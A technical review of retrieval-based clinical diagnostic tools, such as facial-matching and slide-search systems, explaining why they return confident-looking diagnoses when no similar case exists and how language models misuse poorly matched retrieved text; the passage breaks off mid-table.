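# Retrieval-based diagnostic tools when no similar case exists: detecting the gap and communicating uncertainty to clinicians

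## How retrieval-based diagnostic tools work and when they lack a close record

A retrieval-based diagnostic tool is a computer program that compares a patient with a stored collection of earlier cases and suggests the diagnoses of the closest matches. The collection, or record library, may hold photographs, microscope slides, hospital notes or written descriptions of diseases. The patient's photograph, slide or list of findings is called the query case. The tool usually produces a ranked differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the findings.

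Much other diagnostic software uses classifiers, which learn a fixed set of diagnoses during training and then score each new patient against every diagnosis in that set. A retrieval tool keeps the earlier patients' records and searches them for each new case. It can therefore propose a disease based on a single earlier patient, which matters because some rare diseases have only one or two.

A retrieval-based tool can support a diagnosis only if its library contains a record similar enough to the query case. A query case without such a record is a no-close-record case. Most tools still return a ranked list for it, because ranking requires only that some records be more similar to the query than others.

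### From a photograph to a ranked list

Suppose a geneticist uploads a frontal photograph of a child whose face suggests an inherited syndrome. GestaltMatcher is a tool for matching such photographs. *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval in Rare Genetic Disorder* (Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues, 2026) describes how its successor, GestaltMatcher-Arc, processes them.

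A neural network, the encoder, first converts the photograph into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The encoder is trained so that the embeddings of similar cases should lie close together. One training method, which *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection* (2026) applied to skin lesions, takes a reference image, a second image of the same class and a third of a different class, and adjusts the network until the reference lies nearer to the second than to the third. GestaltMatcher-Arc computes twelve embeddings per photograph, from three networks and four variants of the image, and averages the resulting distances.

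Next the tool compares the child's embedding with the embedding of every record. The usual measure is cosine distance:

cosine distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two embeddings, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance runs from 0 (same direction) through 1 (perpendicular) to 2 (opposite directions). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the query is (3, 4) and a record is (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A record at (4, −3) is at distance 1. Many tools instead show cosine similarity, the fraction before it is subtracted from 1, which is 0.96 for the first record and rises as distance falls.

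The tool then sorts the records by their distance from the query case and keeps the k nearest neighbours. Five is a common default for k. Software for very large libraries often takes shortcuts that find near matches quickly without guaranteeing the nearest one, so it can miss a close record that exists. The tumour-slide search in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) has this limitation.

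What remains is to turn neighbours into diagnoses. Say the five nearest records to the child's photograph are these:

| Neighbour | Disorder | Distance | 1 / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| 2 | B | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| 3 | B | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 4 | C | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | B | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The basic rule in GestaltMatcher-Arc gives each disorder the position of its nearest record and drops the repeats, so the list reads A, B, C. A distance-weighted vote counts every neighbour, the near ones more heavily:

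share of diagnosis d = (sum of 1/distance over the neighbours with diagnosis d) ÷ (sum of 1/distance over all k neighbours)

Disorder B gets 7.75 of a total of 14.75, or 52.5%. A gets 33.9% and C 13.6%, so the same five records now rank B first. The 52.5% is B's share among these five records, not the probability that the child has disorder B. Doubling all five distances would not change it.

The ranking rule substantially affects accuracy. Hustinx and colleagues kept the same encoder and changed only the steps after it. They compared each patient with the average embedding of every disorder as well as with single records, and pooled a patient's photographs when there were several. Averaged over disorders, the rate at which the correct disorder ranked first rose from 38.5% to 48.8% for disorders included in the encoder's training, and from 19.4% to 23.8% for those that were not.

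### The main families of tools

Among retrieval-based diagnostic tools, facial matching tools have the most closely studied library, the GestaltMatcher Database. The version Hustinx and colleagues used holds 15,381 photographs of 11,548 patients with 710 rare genetic disorders.

Pathologists can search slides similarly. *Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* introduced the H&E Retrieval Engine, a public website where the user submits a region of a tumour slide prepared with the standard stains and gets back images containing similar regions from a 21.2-terabyte collection. In dermatology, the query can also be text. *MedPMC* (2026) tested searches that use a description of a lesion's form to find matching skin images, with a test set built from 10,524 patient images at the Yale New Haven hospitals.

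Other tools match findings coded in a standard medical vocabulary, which suits rare diseases that have no distinctive facial features or appearance under the microscope. *Retrieval-Based Diagnostic Decision Support* (Abdullahi and Mercurio, 2024) describes one such system, CliniqIR. It uses a large medical thesaurus to extract medical terms from a patient's note, searches 33 million abstracts in the PubMed literature database, and keeps the 100 best matches. It then builds the differential from the conditions named in those abstracts, giving most weight to conditions that are frequent there and uncommon elsewhere. CliniqIR's library contains only literature, whereas the program described in *Construction of Cohorts of Similar Patients From Automatic Extraction of Medical Concepts* (Gérardin, Mageau and colleagues, 2022) compares patients. That program extracts symptoms and disorders from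 Paris hospital reports, sorts them into 22 medical fields such as respiratory or immune, and computes a distance between two patients field by field.

Case-based reasoning, an older tradition, follows a cycle of four stages: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise it if necessary, and retain the new case. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders*, built SupportPrim PT on this pattern for Norwegian physiotherapists. It guides treatment and makes no diagnosis, but its retrieval stage is unusually easy to follow. Each of 29 attributes has a weight and a rule that scores how similar two patients are from 0 to 1. In a shortened example with five attributes, mental distress has weight 8, number of pain sites has weight 2, and expectations, sleep and work ability have weight 4 each. A stored patient who scores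 0.8 on mental distress and 1.0 on everything else has a similarity of (8 × 0.8 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 4) / 22 = 0.93. The next three patients score 0.87, 0.73 and 0.62. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, use the same cycle in a diagnostic assistant for African clinics without internet access. A clinician can correct and save an assessment, and the software shows it again, labelled with its date and origin, when a patient with the same symptoms, age group and sex comes in.

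The newest family of tools uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives the retrieved cases and writes the answer. This method has its own kinds of failure when the retrieved cases do not fit the new one. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) describes a system that stores an embedding, the key findings and the expert diagnosis for each past skin case, and retrieves the closest cases by cosine similarity. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used a similar method for wound photographs, adding the most similar earlier images to the model's input.

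One reason clinicians and developers value these tools is that the evidence is an earlier case that a person can inspect. PathSearch, a slide-search system described in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), retrieves earlier slides together with their reports, so a pathologist can check whether the slides are really similar and whether the earlier diagnosis was sound. A classifier score alone gives the pathologist no earlier case to check.

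The other reason is that a new disease can be added to the library without retraining. Someone can add a record, or store the average embedding of a few records, and the next search will include it. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) used average embeddings to add new classes of skin lesion. But retrieval is less accurate for diseases the encoder wasn't trained on. Of the 710 disorders in the GestaltMatcher Database, 361 have six or fewer patients, and Hustinx and colleagues kept these out of the encoder's training. With the basic ranking rule, the correct disorder appeared among the first ten suggestions 34.9% of the time for these disorders, compared with 65.5% for those in the training data.

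### Top-k sensitivity and AUROC

Figures such as "among the first ten" are top-k sensitivities, where k is a position in the list of diagnoses, not the number of neighbours. For example, in a group of ten patients, the correct diagnoses for nine might appear at positions 1, 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 15, 28 and 40, while the tenth patient has a disease with no record in the library. Top-1 sensitivity is then 2 out of 10, or 20%, top-10 sensitivity is 60% and top-30 sensitivity is 80%.

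The tenth patient's diagnosis is missing from the library, so the tool cannot propose it at any rank. If the evaluators leave that patient out, top-10 sensitivity rises to 6 out of 9, or 67%, and top-30 sensitivity to 89%, though the tool is no better. Published evaluations commonly leave such patients out. In *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, Reiter, Pantel and colleagues (2024) found average top-1, top-10 and top-30 sensitivities of 43%, 67% and 76% for GestaltMatcher, and 56%, 79% and 88% for DeepGestalt, a classifier for the same kind of photograph. They calculated these only for syndromes that each tool could suggest. This is a reasonable way to measure ranking, but it leaves out patients whose disease is missing from the library, and a hospital that expects many such patients should expect lower figures.

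AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Suppose three patients with a syndrome have top similarity scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unaffected people have scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, it is useful for comparing scores but does not show how many false alarms a particular warning threshold would cause.

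A tool with good top-k sensitivity tends to rank the right record high when it exists, but can still be bad at detecting that no right record exists. That requires separating cases that have a right record from cases that don't, which the tool's makers may never have tested.

### Four situations with no close record

A close record can be missing for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Retaking a blurred photograph may solve the problem, but it won't help a child whose disease has never been described. A case can also lack a close record without being out-of-distribution (unlike the cases on which the tool was built or validated). For example, a child with a new syndrome may have an ordinary photograph that the encoder can handle, yet have no counterpart in the library.

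The patient may have no disease of the kind the tool covers. For example, a paediatrician may photograph a boy whose slow speech turns out to be caused by hearing loss after repeated ear infections. The library contains only patients with syndromes, so the tool can only suggest syndromes. Reiter and colleagues tested the tools on 323 photographs of unaffected people. GestaltMatcher's top suggestion had a median score of 0.420 for them and 0.427 for a matched group of patients. Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder with fairly mild facial signs, was among the thirty suggestions for 84% of the unaffected people. The AUROC for telling affected from unaffected people was 0.55 for GestaltMatcher, barely above chance, 0.73 for DeepGestalt, and 0.86 for D-Score, a separate program trained to detect unusual facial features. The GestaltMatcher version tested predates the encoder that Hustinx and colleagues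 used, so the 0.55 may not apply to newer versions.

In other patients, the disease is within the tool's field but the diagnosis is absent from the library. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* describes a recessive disorder of brain development in children with changes to both copies of the gene. Before the disorder was described, a child who had it could not have matched any record under the right name, however good the photograph and the encoder. The closest match might have been a patient with ReNU syndrome, which other changes in the same gene cause, and this would have been a useful hint but the wrong diagnosis. A library can also include a diagnosis but have very few patients with it. Gérardin and colleagues planned to test their search on six conditions but had too few patients to analyse two of them, Takayasu arteritis (a rare inflammation of the large arteries)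 and the pregnancy complications of antiphospholipid syndrome (a clotting disorder).

A library may contain many cases of a disorder but few that resemble the patient's form of it. For example, it may illustrate a syndrome mostly with European schoolchildren when the patient is an infant of Nigerian parents. *GestaltMatcher Database* (Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues, 2024) reported that 67% of the patients in an earlier version of the database were of European ancestry and 7% of African ancestry. On the six disorders that both groups shared, accuracy was 17 percentage points higher for the European group, but six disorders is a small basis and the size of the gap could well change with more data. Across all test images, the correct disorder ranked first for 62.1% of African images and 55.5% of European ones, but the European images covered many more disorders, including very rare and difficult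 ones. Adding records of non-European patients to the library, without changing the encoder, raised top-1 accuracy for non-European groups and left it unchanged for Europeans. Among age groups, accuracy was lowest for children under one year.

Finally, the library may hold a good match that the input hides, as when a toddler will not look at the camera and is photographed half from the side. *FaceKit* (2026), which computes facial measurements from photographs, reports that a rotated head can make a face appear less symmetric, and that the measured difference between patients and controls shrank considerably when similar head positions were compared. The geneticist could mistake the effect of a turned head for a sign of disease, and the encoder could produce an embedding that reflects the same error. Input of the wrong type causes a more obvious form of this problem. A face encoder will produce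 an embedding from a photograph of a rash if no earlier check rejects the image, and that embedding will still have five nearest neighbours.

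## Why a search for similar cases returns a diagnosis when nothing is similar

A search that sorts records by distance always puts one of them first, even if all of them are far from the patient. Sorting doesn't compare the distances with a fixed standard, so the list is never empty unless the developers add a separate rule. This alone explains why the tool returns a diagnosis. Other steps can make that diagnosis look well supported.

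### Two patients with the same vote

Suppose a tool that uses cosine distance retrieves five neighbours for each of two children.

| Neighbour | Diagnosis | Distance, first child | Distance, second child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | A | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 3 | B | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | A | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| 5 | A | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Diagnosis A wins the vote 4 to 1 for both children. Weighting the votes by distance does not help, because each of the second child's distances is four times the first child's and the factor cancels out. A's weighted share is 80.4% for both children.

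The two children differ in their distance from the retrieved records. The nearest record is at 0.20 for the first child and 0.80 for the second, and the average distances to the five neighbours are 0.25 and 1.00 respectively. An average of 1.00 means that the second child's neighbours have no measured resemblance to the child. A clinician who sees only "diagnosis A, four of five similar cases" cannot tell these two situations apart.

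Whether 0.80 counts as far depends on the encoder. Hustinx and colleagues measured distances between pairs of photographs in the GestaltMatcher Database. Pairs with different disorders were 0.966 apart on average. Pairs with the same disorder averaged 0.746 if the encoder had been trained on that disorder and 0.799 if it had not. In that tool, 0.80 is an ordinary distance between two patients who share a rare diagnosis. A raw distance therefore needs calibrating on the tool's own data before anyone can use it as a warning.

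Library size also matters, because the search picks the closest of thousands of records. Suppose one unrelated photograph in 1,000 lies within 0.70 of the child's. A library of 13,675 photographs, the average size in the tests by Hustinx and colleagues, would then contain about 14 accidental matches within that distance. Adding records increases the number of both true and accidental matches.

### A fixed number of neighbours

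Developers usually choose k in advance, and the search returns k records however distant they are. Distant records can therefore outvote, or nearly outvote, a good match. Suppose the library has a single patient with the child's disorder, at distance 0.15, and the next four records all have disorder C and lie at 0.70. A simple vote favours C by 4 to 1. A vote weighted by the inverse of distance favours the right disorder, but only by 6.67 to 5.71, or 54% of the total weight. Matching records are often this scarce for rare diseases. For the 361 rarest disorders in the GestaltMatcher Database, the library in those tests held about three photographs per disorder, so a five-neighbour search would typically have to fill at least two places with photographs of other disorders.

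*Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* (Valko, Cooper and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that looked for unusual decisions to admit pneumonia patients to hospital or treat them at home. It compared each patient with the 40 closest of the 2,286 others in a data set from the early 1990s. Valko and colleagues recognized a weakness in this method. The number of comparable patients varies with the patient and the database, so the 40 closest may include some who are not similar. They planned to keep only patients who were close enough.

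*Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* (Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian tool for spine surgery that retrieves the 50 most similar earlier patients and shows how they fared a year after the operation. The tool reports outcomes and makes no diagnosis. Retrieved patients must be of the same sex, within five years of age and within five points on a 100-point disability scale. With those limits, the search found 50 patients for 97% of the test cases. It found fewer for the other 3%, which is useful because it shows that too few earlier patients were similar enough. Without the limits, the search would have made up the number with less similar patients.

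### Scores that add up to 100%

Many programs convert raw scores into shares that sum to one. The usual method is the softmax function:

share of diagnosis d = exp(score of d) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all diagnoses)

Suppose three diagnoses have raw scores of 9, 8 and 6 for one patient and 3, 2 and 0 for another. The first patient matches all three much better, but both get shares of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Subtracting 6 from every score divides the top and bottom of each share's fraction by the same amount, so the shares reflect only the differences between scores and not how well the patient matches overall.

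DeepGestalt, the classifier for facial photographs, uses this function. According to *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis*, it divides the face into regions, computes softmax shares for each region, and combines them into a ranked list of 30 syndromes. If no syndrome stands out, the shares even out and the top one falls, which can give some warning. But a patient with an unknown disease who looks slightly more like one syndrome than the others can still get a high share for that syndrome.

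### Distances bunch together in high dimensions

Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions. A distance adds up one difference per dimension, and when there are many dimensions, the large and small differences tend to average out. For example, random points whose coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 become nearly equidistant as the number of dimensions, m, grows. The standard deviation of the squared distance between pairs of these points, divided by its mean, is about 1.18/√m, which is 118% in one dimension, 12% in 100 and 6% in 400.

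The standard reference for this effect, known as distance concentration, is Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. They considered a query point and a fixed number of data points as m grows. In its simplest form, their theorem concerns the distance D between the query and a random data point:

if Var(D) ÷ (mean of D)² → 0, then for every ε > 0, P(farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance) → 1

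If the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average, the farthest record ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. This can happen even when the dimensions are not independent. In simulations with a million points, the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues also examined about 13,500 real images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. For half of the queries, at least half the collection was no more than three times as far away as the tenth-nearest image.

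Nearest neighbours can still be meaningful if the data vary in only a few underlying dimensions, or if they form tight clusters and the query falls inside one. Developers of medical encoders try to create such clusters by training the encoder to place patients with the same disorder close together. A patient with a well-represented disorder may then fall in the right cluster. A patient with no close record falls outside every cluster, and Beyer and colleagues warn that choosing the nearest cluster is then as unstable as choosing the nearest point in unclustered data. Good retrieval for known disorders is therefore weak evidence about how the tool ranks records for unknown ones.

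### Hub records

In high dimensions, some records also turn up as nearest neighbours far more often than others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gave the first general account of these hub records. For each record x, the paper defines N_k(x) as the number of other records that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k, because each record has k nearest neighbours, but the counts become more unequal as the dimension rises. The paper measures this inequality by skewness, the average of (N_k − mean)³ divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and rises when a few records have very large counts. For 10,000 uniform random points and k = 5, it was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100.

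Hubs arise near the centre of the data. A record close to the centre is closer than average to everything else in any number of dimensions. For normally distributed data, once there are enough dimensions, this advantage provably grows as more are added. Distances also bunch together in high dimensions, so a modest advantage is enough to put the record on a great many lists of nearest neighbours. Real data usually form groups, and the hubs tend to sit near the centres of those groups. In a library of faces, the hubs would probably be faces without extreme features.

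Neural-network embeddings have the problem too. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) attributes this to the embeddings crowding into a narrow core of the space. *GICDM* (2026) measured hubs in several image encoders. In the least affected case, a collection of everyday photographs, the most popular 1% of images appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other images more than four times as often as average. Without hubs, they would appear slightly more than twice as often as average. Another 10% of images were never among the five nearest neighbours of any other image, compared with under 1% if there were no hubs. In a diagnostic library, images that are never retrieved matter as much as the hubs, since one of them could be the only example of a patient's disease.

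These counts use queries drawn from the same collection as the records, but a case with no similar record may come from outside it. *Balance Act* (2023) proves, under idealised assumptions, that if the records and the queries follow two different but symmetric distributions, hubs (records that match many queries) are highly similar to points from both. An unusual query would then tend to match the same hubs as other queries.

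There is less direct medical evidence. Radovanović and colleagues analysed 50 real data sets, and the medical ones showed moderate skewness at k = 10: 0.56 for a diabetes table with eight measurements per patient, 1.25 for gene activity in lung cancer, and 1.98 for a heart-rhythm table with 279 measurements. The highest value, 8.80, came from film reviews. The medical data sets are tables of measurements, not working diagnostic tools, so they show that hubs occur in medical data but not how often a hub misleads a clinician. Radovanović and colleagues also note that hubs do not arise when only points within a fixed distance count as neighbours, which is another argument against a fixed k.

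### What the comparison leaves out

A retrieval tool can compare patients only on the features that its encoder receives and keeps in the embedding. GestaltMatcher-Arc crops each photograph to a face of 112 by 112 pixels, so it cannot compare children's hands, height or build. Its developers fine-tuned two of its three networks to tell 349 disorders apart. Features that do not help with that task can be lost from the embedding, including features that would distinguish a disorder outside the 349. Two children whom a geneticist could easily tell apart may then have nearly identical embeddings, and the small distance between those embeddings would not alert a clinician to the difference.

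The distances reported by Hustinx and colleagues fit this account. For disorders in the training data, a pair of photographs with different disorders was farther apart than a pair with the same disorder 95.7% of the time, compared with 83.4% for other disorders. The true difference may be smaller, because about 88% of the library photographs for disorders in the training data were training images, which the encoder had learned to place near each other. Photographs of new patients would probably separate less cleanly.

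The opposite fault is to keep features that are irrelevant to the question. Valko and colleagues found that irrelevant and duplicated items in the patient record impaired ordinary distance measures. A panel of three physicians reviewed 100 admission decisions and judged 23 of them unusual. The researchers scored each method only in the range where at most one normal case in 20 triggers an alert. Using the 40 closest patients, straight-line distance reached 8.0% of the maximum score, and a distance learned from past admission decisions reached 20.2%. Guessing would reach 2.5%. The learned distance suits admission decisions, but there is no reason to expect it to work for a different question about the same patients.

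For tools that match coded findings, the usual trouble is findings that many diseases share. Imagine a child with developmental delay, low muscle tone, seizures and a coloboma, which is a gap in part of the eye. Record P shares the first three findings. Record Q shares the delay and the coloboma. By a simple count P wins, 3 to 2. A common correction gives each finding a weight of log₂(1/frequency), so that rare findings count for more:

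| Finding | Share of records with it | Weight | In record P | In record Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental delay | 1 in 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Low muscle tone | 1 in 4 | 2 | yes | no |
| Seizures | 1 in 4 | 2 | yes | no |
| Coloboma | 1 in 64 | 6 | no | yes |
| Total weight shared | | | 5 | 7 |

Q now ranks first. But if the library did not contain Q or anything like it, P would rank first under either rule, because it matches on three findings that are weak evidence of the cause. If those findings occurred independently, about one record in 32 would have all three, or some 310 in a library of 10,000. They tend to occur together, so the real number would be higher. The weights improve the ranking, but the only sign that the best match is poor is its total of 5 out of a possible 11, which a ranked list may not show.

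### A test with unaffected faces

Reiter and colleagues tested facial matching on 323 unaffected people, for whom the right answer is that they have no syndrome. The full set held 4,796 frontal photographs, one per person, and excluded images used to train the tools. Besides the unaffected people, it included 4,473 patients with 486 syndromes between them, and one group of 323 patients matched the unaffected people in age, sex and ethnicity. For GestaltMatcher and DeepGestalt, the researchers compared the scores of the first suggestion, and for D-Score they compared its single output.

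| Tool | Median score, unaffected people | Median scores, three patient groups | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GestaltMatcher | 0.42 | 0.39 to 0.43 | 0.55 |
| DeepGestalt | 0.23 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.73 |
| D-Score | 0.07 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.86 |

In two of the three patient groups, GestaltMatcher's median top score was lower than for the unaffected people. Unlike the distance in the five-neighbour example, which separated the two children, this similarity score failed to separate patients from unaffected people, because unaffected faces were about as similar to the stored patients as other patients' faces were. DeepGestalt did better even though its scores come from normalised shares. Showing a clinician the raw similarity is therefore not a safeguard until someone has checked that it falls when a person has no true match among the stored patients.

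D-Score's developers built it to make this distinction, but it has its own biases. Unaffected people scored higher as they got older, and unaffected men scored higher than unaffected women. Among patients, those with Rett syndrome, whose facial signs are mild, scored lowest. D-Score also doesn't measure whether the library contains a similar case. A child with distinctive facial signs and a disease that no one has described should get a high D-Score and still have no close record in the library.

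Reiter and colleagues suggest using GestaltMatcher as a second step for patients who get no match or only weak matches from DeepGestalt. That could help with very rare disorders, since GestaltMatcher suggested 1,128 syndromes in the study, compared with 340 for DeepGestalt. But the people with weak DeepGestalt matches will include many who have no syndrome, and judging by these results, GestaltMatcher would give them a list of syndromes that looks no different from the lists it gives other patients.

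### Why Angelman syndrome keeps appearing

GestaltMatcher included Angelman syndrome in its first 30 suggestions for 84% of the unaffected people and 72% of the patients who had a different syndrome. A random choice of 30 from its 1,128 syndromes would include it 2.7% of the time. Only four syndromes appeared on more than half of the lists for either group.

Angelman, fragile X and Rett syndromes were all frequent false suggestions, which the paper attributes to their rather mild facial features. An ordinary face differs less from a face with mild features than from a more distinctive one. Another possible explanation is that a few Angelman photographs are hub records, lying so near the centre of the embedding space that they are close to nearly every other photograph.

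Hustinx and colleagues' work suggests a third possibility, that a disorder with many photographs has more chances of an accidental match. If each unrelated photograph had a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing close to the query, a disorder with 200 photographs would have at least one such match 18% of the time, and a disorder with three photographs 0.3% of the time. In their tests on patients with the rarest disorders, the correct disorder ranked first 31.2% of the time when the library contained only those disorders, and 19.4% when it also contained the better-represented ones. For patients with well-represented disorders, adding the rare ones made little difference (38.9% against 38.5%). Large groups of photographs crowding out small ones would explain this pattern, though the encoder's poorer handling of rare disorders probably contributes.

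DeepGestalt has no library of patients to search, yet it suggested Angelman syndrome for 83% of the unaffected people, which suggests that hub records are not the full explanation. Across all syndromes, the false-suggestion rates of DeepGestalt and GestaltMatcher had a correlation of 0.91, so the cause probably lies at least partly in something they share. GestaltMatcher builds its embedding from the same kind of network as DeepGestalt. Mild features could lead to false suggestions through that network, as could a large number of Angelman photographs in the training data. The mild-feature and hub explanations also overlap, because a mildly affected face is likely to lie near the centre, where hubs form.

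Three experiments would help to separate them:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild features | Geneticists rate how mild each syndrome looks, without seeing the tool's output | Mild syndromes recur even when the library has few photographs of them |
| Hub records | Record which Angelman photograph put the syndrome on each list, then remove the most frequent ones and search again | A handful of photographs account for most lists, and the 84% falls sharply without them |
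| Many photographs | Repeat the search with the same number of photographs for every disorder | Angelman syndrome drops back towards the other syndromes |

The second experiment takes the least work. The 84% corresponds to about 270 unaffected people. If five photographs produced nearly all of those suggestions, the developers could inspect or down-weight them. If a hundred photographs produced two or three each, removing a few would help little, because the search would return the next-closest Angelman photograph instead. Free software such as *scikit-hubness* (2019) can count hubs and correct for them in several ways. Neither Reiter and colleagues nor Hustinx and colleagues report counts for individual photographs.

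### Later versions

The AUROC of 0.55 was measured with GestaltMatcher 0.8.0, and the software has changed since. *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis* used version 1.2.0, and *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome* used version 2.6.0. Both used the software to study particular syndromes, not to separate patients from unaffected people. Hustinx and colleagues' evaluation of GestaltMatcher-Arc is much larger, but it included only patients whose disorders were in the library, and no unaffected people. Their improvements make the correct disorder rank higher when it is in the library. It is not known whether the newer encoders also give lower scores when the correct disorder is missing, and a hospital should not assume that they do.

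Version 2.6.0 of D-Score now classes a face as having unusual features if the face scores above 0.75. Its developers trained it only for children, which makes sense given how the earlier version scored older adults.

Some tools do use absolute distance to judge similarity. *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities* describes running one patient's photograph through two programs, FaceMatch and GestaltMatcher. FaceMatch treats distances above 0.85 as uninformative, 0.80 to 0.85 as mild similarity and anything lower as a possible match. From the face alone, it found no match. GestaltMatcher returned a top-ten list with the gene *ARID1B* in first place. When the clinicians limited FaceMatch to genes that sequencing had already flagged, *ARID1B* came first there too, at 0.819, a mild similarity. FaceMatch's cut-off therefore held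 back a weak match until there was other evidence for it, while GestaltMatcher's ranked list included the gene from the start.

Cut-offs do not transfer between programs. *Comprehensive Assessment of the KDM2B‐Associated Neurodevelopmental Disorder and the 12q24.31 Microdeletion Syndrome* used a GestaltMatcher distance of 0.915 as its limit for facial similarity, a value that FaceMatch would class as uninformative. The study used that limit to test whether groups of patients with related genetic changes resembled one another. In one group, 97.5% of the pairs fell below it, compared with 36.4% in another. A limit that works for comparing groups may be far too high for a single patient, because the patient's nearest record is the closest of thousands.

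## What language models do with retrieved cases that do not fit

A ranked list shows the clinician the retrieved records, and some tools include a distance or similarity score for each one. With retrieval-augmented generation, the clinician instead reads a few paragraphs that a language model has written from those records, usually without the scores.

### How the distances disappear

*MultiDx* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works partly in this way. It scores about 13,000 earlier case reports by the words they share with the new case and adds the ten best to the model's input, each with its reasoning and final diagnosis. The program uses the scores only to choose the ten, so the input has the same layout whether the reports are excellent matches or merely the least bad available. The model can detect a poor fit only from the text.

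Recognizing that a retrieved case does not fit can be difficult even when the retrieved text is detailed. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic system called Deep-DxSearch and gives the example of a 58-year-old man with six months of worsening weakness, a drooping eyelid and numb hands and feet. He had systemic lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease. The system searched its patient records with a list of his findings. The first three patients it retrieved had Guillain-Barré syndrome, chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (both nerve diseases) and a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Guillain-Barré syndrome usually reaches its worst within four weeks, so it is a poor match for a six-month decline, but the search terms did not include duration. A neurologist would probably notice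 the mismatch. The model also has to detect it, but each record listed only the patient's findings and confirmed disease, with no similarity score to signal a poor match.

### An expert check of 200 questions

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), since revised to include newer models, examines how poorly matched passages affect what a model writes. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 case questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question twice, first without retrieved text and then with 16 passages from a collection of PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia.

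Each question had a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. Eighteen annotators, nine medical students and nine residents or clinical fellows, made 80,482 judgments about which passages contained those facts, which passages the models cited, and whether the answers were true and complete.

Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant (about 3.5 of the 16 per question). For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. That share was 37% for the examination cases, which resemble diagnostic queries more than the patients' questions do. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B included some of that material in its answer.

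These were mostly failed searches, since a collection of tens of millions of passages probably held the necessary facts somewhere. A hospital's library of a few thousand patients will more often lack a similar case, but the model's input looks the same whether the search missed the case or the library never had one.

The models often cited irrelevant passages as support. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, and it left about half of the relevant retrieved passages uncited. In one answer it called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. A clinician who sees a reference after the claim could easily take it as evidence. Some references, 11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's, did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers searched for a sample of these and could not confirm that 13.3%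 of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

Answers were also slightly less accurate with retrieval. The researchers counted a response as factual only if every statement in it was true. GPT-4o gave 136 factual responses out of 200 (68.0%) without retrieval and 124 (62.0%) with it. Llama gave 79 (39.5%) without retrieval and 77 (38.5%) with it. These differences could be partly chance, and agreement on factuality was only moderate when a second annotator rechecked a sample of statements. The results are better evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it did serious harm.

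With retrieval, the models also left out facts that they had included without it, which is a less visible problem. Kim and colleagues scored each required fact 1 if the answer covered it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all, then grouped the facts by what had happened to the supporting evidence.

| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o, without and with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without and with retrieval |
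|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
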